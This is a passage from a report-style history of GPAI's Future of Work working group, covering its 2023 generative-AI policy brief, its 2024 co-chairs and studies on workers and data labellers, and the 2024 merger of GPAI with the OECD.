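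### The policy brief on generative AI

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed GPAI's priorities. According to GPAI, its members from the United States asked for a quick analysis of what generative AI would mean, and the experts answered governments' questions at a "town hall" meeting in May 2023.

The working group concentrated on generative AI for the rest of the year because so many workers were unsure what it would do to their jobs.

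Its main product was a short policy brief, *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response*, prepared for a GPAI workshop in Montreal in September 2023. The brief drew on a global ILO study of how generative AI could affect the number and quality of jobs. The working group had a direct link to the ILO through the ILO economist Janine Berg, who was a member and helped to lead AI for Fair Work.

Most of the debate at the time was about which jobs the technology would replace and which it would enhance. The brief drew attention to workers for whom the outcome was still unclear, and called them the "Big Unknown". They numbered 281 million, or nearly 9 per cent of the world's workforce, according to the summary on *The Future of Work Working Group*. The experts argued that these workers' future depended on decisions that governments and employers had yet to make.

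The figure counts people whose work generative AI could change considerably, in a direction that nobody could yet predict, so it is not a forecast of job losses. Some of them might lose their jobs, and others might keep them and get more done. Peissner and Velasco likewise wrote, in a text published by CEMCA, an educational centre in India, that the potential for automation would "neither immediately nor inevitably lead to job displacement". The estimate reflects the technology of 2023, and AI models have become far more capable since.

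The brief's recommendations were for governments, companies, and employers' and workers' organisations, both globally and locally. Fairwork summarises their aim as limiting harm to workers while using the technology to support productivity and decent work. insideHPC reported that the experts wanted governments to start at once and to help employers understand the likely effects. The brief brought productivity back into the group's work two years after the word disappeared from its mandate.

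## Velasco and Shee, 2024: the last projects and the merger with the OECD

Lucía Velasco and Alexandre Shee led the working group in 2024. GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI halfway through the year, and four of the group's five 2024 reports came out after the merger.

### The two co-chairs

Velasco, a Spanish-Argentinian economist, began her career in the Spanish Parliament in 2004. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Lucia Velasco*, she later directed Spain's National Observatory for Technology and Society and led work on AI policy at the World Economic Forum in Geneva. She was a fellow at the European University Institute. By August 2024 she was also working on AI policy at the United Nations.

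Velasco's doctoral research at Maastricht University deals with the balance of power between AI, the economy and workers, according to *Velasco, L*, her page at ROA, the institute where she is a doctoral candidate. Her supervisor, Mark Levels, was one of the working group's external experts. She has also written a book whose Spanish title translates as "Is an algorithm going to replace you?" She and Matthias Peissner wrote that generative AI would affect knowledge work as well as routine tasks, but that people could still shape the outcome. Their text appears in Shadrach's *Future of Work* (2024), a set of slides by another member of the group.

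Shee is a lawyer who also invests in and advises AI companies. He headed partnerships at Element AI, a Canadian company, before becoming a vice president at Sama, the data-labelling firm that the group studied in 2023. Sama announced his appointment to the working group in December 2022. GPAI's experts officially took part as individuals, but Sama attributed the appointment partly to his role there and said he would bring his experience with its "social impact employment model".

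### Shee's evidence to the Canadian parliament

On 7 December 2023, Shee, the incoming co-chair, gave evidence to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on a bill that would have created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (*Evidence*, 2023). He wanted parliament to pass the act, but only after significant changes.

His main objection was that the bill regulated what AI systems produce and ignored the people who collect, label and check the data behind them. He said, without giving a source, that these people do 80 per cent of the work in AI. He argued that because buyers could not see how they were treated, suppliers competed by cutting costs at the workers' expense, which also made the resulting AI worse. He cited a magazine report about a 15-year-old in Pakistan whose tasks paid as little as one cent.

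Shee proposed that companies disclose how they had collected and labelled their data, whether they had used identifiable employees or contractors, and what they had done to rule out child and forced labour. He compared the proposal to a recent Canadian law on forced labour in supply chains. He thought disclosure would add little work, since companies already write instructions for labelling. He urged the government to start at once with the AI systems it bought.

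However, a company can disclose only what it knows. Sama's senior managers had not known how common one-month contracts were, so they might have left one of the worst problems out of such a report.

Shee's comments on the wider labour market closely followed the group's policy brief on generative AI. He told the committee that low-skilled workers were already feeling the economic effects and would need retraining. The committee's chair, who had just watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini model, wondered whether AI still needed so much human labour. Shee replied that millions of people worked behind such systems every day.

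### The connection with Sama

Shee described himself to the committee as "an executive at a multinational AI company" and did not name Sama. Another witness, Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, said that Sama's contracts with Meta and OpenAI had traumatised workers, and she questioned its claim to be an ethical company. Nobody at the hearing mentioned that Shee worked at Sama, and he did not respond to her criticism.

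Other sources had made his job public. Sama had announced it a year earlier, and insideHPC mentioned it when reporting that he had contributed to the policy brief.

He joined the working group a few months before the researchers visited Sama, helped with the study on the company's behalf, and became co-chair soon after the rating appeared. There is no public record of whether he declared an interest to GPAI, and no evidence that he influenced the score or that the study had anything to do with his becoming co-chair. The group's list for 2024 gives no employer for either co-chair, so it is unclear whether he still worked at Sama then.

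### Generative AI in Latin America

The largest of the new interview studies, *Voices of Change*, covered Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica. Its researchers held more than 60 interviews with workers, businesspeople, union leaders and representatives of business associations. They chose fields they expected generative AI to affect most: customer service, graphic design and photography, copywriting and journalism, and software development.

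Fernando Schapachnik of the University of Buenos Aires, who helped to lead the project, worried that if a company automated a South American call centre with software written in Europe, the region would lose the old jobs and any new ones would appear elsewhere.

According to the summary on *The Future of Work Working Group*, the interviews did not support the widespread fear of mass job losses. Adoption was still limited, and generative AI was changing tasks more than it was eliminating jobs. The findings differed most clearly from predictions in software development. Studies that score jobs by their tasks predicted a high level of replacement there, but the researchers found that the technology complemented programmers' work. They were more concerned that jobs would become less secure.

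The study is good evidence that a high AI exposure score does not by itself mean that people are losing their jobs. It is weaker evidence about what happens once most companies use AI, because few did at the time. The finding about programmers also concerns the tools of 2024, which were much less capable than those of 2026.

### Roundtables on three continents

Velasco and Peissner led a second project, which asked officials, researchers and interest groups what they expected from generative AI. Davide Monaco and Laura Nurski of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, wrote the project's report, *Generative AI and the future of work global dialogue* (Monaco and Nurski, 2025). The table draws on that report.

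| Place and date in 2024 | Participants | From national authorities | From trade unions | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brasília, 25 September | 31 | 17 | 0 | Fear of job losses, unequal access to technology |
| Brussels, 25 October | 17 | 0 | 3 | Working conditions, dialogue between employers and workers |
| Singapore (online), 8 November | 15 | 2 | 0 | AI literacy for all citizens, redesign of jobs |

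Participants on all three continents saw both benefits and risks, and none of the groups expected a world without work or mass unemployment. They talked mostly about the number of jobs and said little about whether AI could make work safer or more attractive by taking over menial tasks. Participants in Brussels described employers as afraid of missing out and workers as more cautious. Those in Singapore found the effects hard to predict because so many people in the region work in tiny firms or without formal employment.

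Monaco and Nurski present these as regional perspectives, but the choice of guests may explain some of the differences. The Brussels meeting was the only one with trade unionists, and its participants voiced the strongest concerns about job quality. More than half of the participants in Brasília came from national authorities. About a week before each meeting, all participants also received a paper summarising recent research, so their answers were not entirely independent of the studies the roundtables were meant to complement.

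### Workers, students and data labellers

Empower AI Workers was a project led by Yann Ferguson, who had run the survey of AI in workplaces, and Saiph Savage, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. Its researchers interviewed freelancers and other professionals in Latin America, Japan and the United States about how they used AI and what difficulties they had. The researchers called the results preliminary and said their conclusions also drew on their wider knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the comparison between regions comes from the interviews.

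The project was also supposed to create tools that help workers, because its leaders thought that too many AI products were designed to replace workers. Savage wrote on her blog, in *Driving the Future of Work in Mexico through Artificial Intelligence* (littlesaiph, 2024), that she had secured €20,000 for student internships. The students worked on assistants that would make it easier for Mexican citizens to get passports. This purpose is useful, but it is closer to improving a public service than to giving workers more control over AI.

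The Japanese students continued their survey and collected 34 more cases. Fifteen of the systems took over mental work in services, compared with ten of the 45 in the survey of 2022 to 2023. This looks like a shift towards replacing people, though Arisa Ema, who presented the results, warned that the students chose the organisations themselves and may have preferred the kinds of AI that were in the news. Her account is in Tokyo College's *GPAI Future of Work* (2025), a report on an event at the University of Tokyo.

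AI for Fair Work, meanwhile, returned to data labelling. Fairwork's *Who Powers AI?* (2025) evaluates Humans in the Loop, a company that labels data and monitors AI systems for clients, and also analyses the wider industry to which such work is outsourced. This made it broader than the Sama study. Humans in the Loop is in the same business as Sama, so the group was again studying Shee's industry, this time while he was co-chair. The slides from August 2024 name Callum Cant and Funda Ustek Spilda as the project's leaders.

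### Two projects without a published report

The group had also planned trials of generative AI with medical practitioners in the Netherlands, Tanzania and Indonesia. *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* still lists the project for 2024 but has no report on it. The slides from August 2024 omit it and describe the roundtables, which are not in the archive's list of projects. The group may have replaced the trials with the roundtables, but there is no record of such a decision or of any trial taking place.

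The AI literacy project in India began at GPAI's workshop in Montreal as an idea for factory workers. The plan for 2024 was a course for employees of small and medium-sized companies, but by August its leaders, Maya Sherman and Basheerhamad Shadrach, had redirected it to farmers. They designed mobile phone lessons told as stories in local languages and planned to test them with 20,000 farmers in Maharashtra. They expected results by December 2024 and wanted to expand the course by March 2025.

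One of Shadrach's slides describes the course as "tested", although according to the text below, the test was still to come. The archive contains no report on this project either, and it is not known whether the pilot took place.

### How GPAI joined the OECD

The merger began with a dispute over where GPAI's secretariat should be. The OECD hosted it under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members negotiated that year but could not reach a new agreement. In the concept note that set out the merger, GPAI (2024) did not explain why the talks had failed.

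The members extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. They also set up a working group, initially of 18 governments, which met five times between January and May. The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form an integrated partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name.

On 7 March the Executive Council chose the partnership. It approved a draft on 4 June, on condition that the text clarify the role of the support centres, and approved the final version on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the hosting agreement expired, to comment, and silence counted as approval. According to *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (India's Ministry of Electronics & IT, 2024), the ministers announced the partnership in New Delhi on 3 July.

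The new body included every member of GPAI and the OECD on an equal footing. It was also cheaper, because it needed only one secretariat. Members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would initially contribute €20,000 a year, while the contribution to GPAI's old secretariat had been €54,000.

### What the merger changed

| | Under GPAI's 2022 terms | Under the 2024 concept note |
|---|---|---|
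| Co-chairs | Could observe Steering Committee meetings only when it took no decisions | Sit on a Steering Group that prepares decisions, and observe the Plenary that makes them |
| Experts | Three-year renewable terms, with a limit per member | No time limits, in a single community with the OECD's experts |
| Paris centre | Supported the experts' projects and organised meetings | Also sits on the Steering Group, observes the Plenary and can propose and lead projects |
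| Reports | The project leads approved them | The Plenary, made up of member governments, approves them by consensus |

The co-chairs gained better access to governments, since they could now propose projects directly to the Steering Group. But the experts lost the final say over reports in the official programme. The secretariat would write these reports in consultation with them, and any one government could block a report because the Plenary decided by consensus.

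GPAI also allowed the experts to run projects outside the official programme, under a related brand, after giving governments three weeks to comment. These projects would receive nothing from the partnership's budget, but the Paris centre was well placed to support them because France continued to fund it directly. A study as critical of a large company as the one on Amazon would probably have a better chance of going ahead outside the official programme.

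The concept note did not set a term for co-chairs, explain how the groups would choose them, or settle the future of each group. The secretariat was to look for gaps and overlaps between GPAI's four groups and the OECD's six. None of the six dealt specifically with work, so none obviously overlapped with the working group.

The experts planned the reports of December 2024 when governments did not have to approve a report's text, but published them after the rules had changed. The reports therefore carry a notice that they were not subject to members' approval and do not reflect members' positions. The notice does not mean that governments had read the reports and rejected them. Monaco and Nurski noted that the working group itself had agreed to release the report on the roundtables. The OECD has put the same notice on the archive page, where it also covers the older reports, back to 2020.

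### The working group in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether the partnership still has an active expert group on work. In February 2026, the OECD's *The Future of Work* described the group and its mandate in the present tense but named no chair. Velasco's undated biographies at Oxford and Maastricht call her co-chair of an "OECD-GPAI" initiative on the future of work, and RegHorizon's *Lucia Velasco*, also undated, calls her co-chair of GPAI's work on the subject. There is no record of Shee as co-chair after 2024, or of a successor to either of them.

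AI's effect on work was still under discussion in September 2026, when a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly received a draft resolution on the OECD's part in assessing it. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, warned of "major threats" as well as significant opportunities.

Much of the practical work moved to the support centres. The Paris centre set up the AI@work labs, a network of local research groups. One of these is LaborIA, where Ferguson is scientific director. Aurélie Simard, the head of Inria's centre, coordinates the network, according to the conference programme by the French organisation Arborus (2026). According to the OECD's summary of *AI@Work Labs* (2026), the network is meant to make the views of employees who are not managers more visible, as the Observation Platform had tried to do.

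*AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026), the network's first yearly report, carries a notice that members did not approve it. This report has the notice because the Paris centre produced it on its own, not because of the timing of the merger.

The student community moved to Tokyo. According to Ema Laboratory, the laboratory had run the Japanese team since 2021, and the new support centre at NICT took over as its secretariat from 2025. The students had proposed their survey as one of the projects outside the official programme. They gathered in January 2026 and met in March to present their results.

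Yuko Harayama, the working group's first co-chair, heads the Tokyo centre. The Japanese government had proposed the centre in December 2023, and it opened on 1 July 2024, as the merger took effect. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* names her as its secretary-general in May 2025, but it is not clear when she took the post. More than 170 people from 41 countries attended the workshop, which she opened that month. Work was not among its four themes, though one group proposed "AI Living Labs" where people could share examples of AI in use. Uday B. Desai's Living Lab had a similar purpose, but there is no evidence that the idea came from him.

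At the University of Tokyo event in March 2025, Harayama discussed AI systems that can decide and act without human intervention. She argued that people first had to consider how much control they could keep over such systems, and that this question was already urgent. Ema concluded that the survey's categories of AI, which the students were still using, needed updating.
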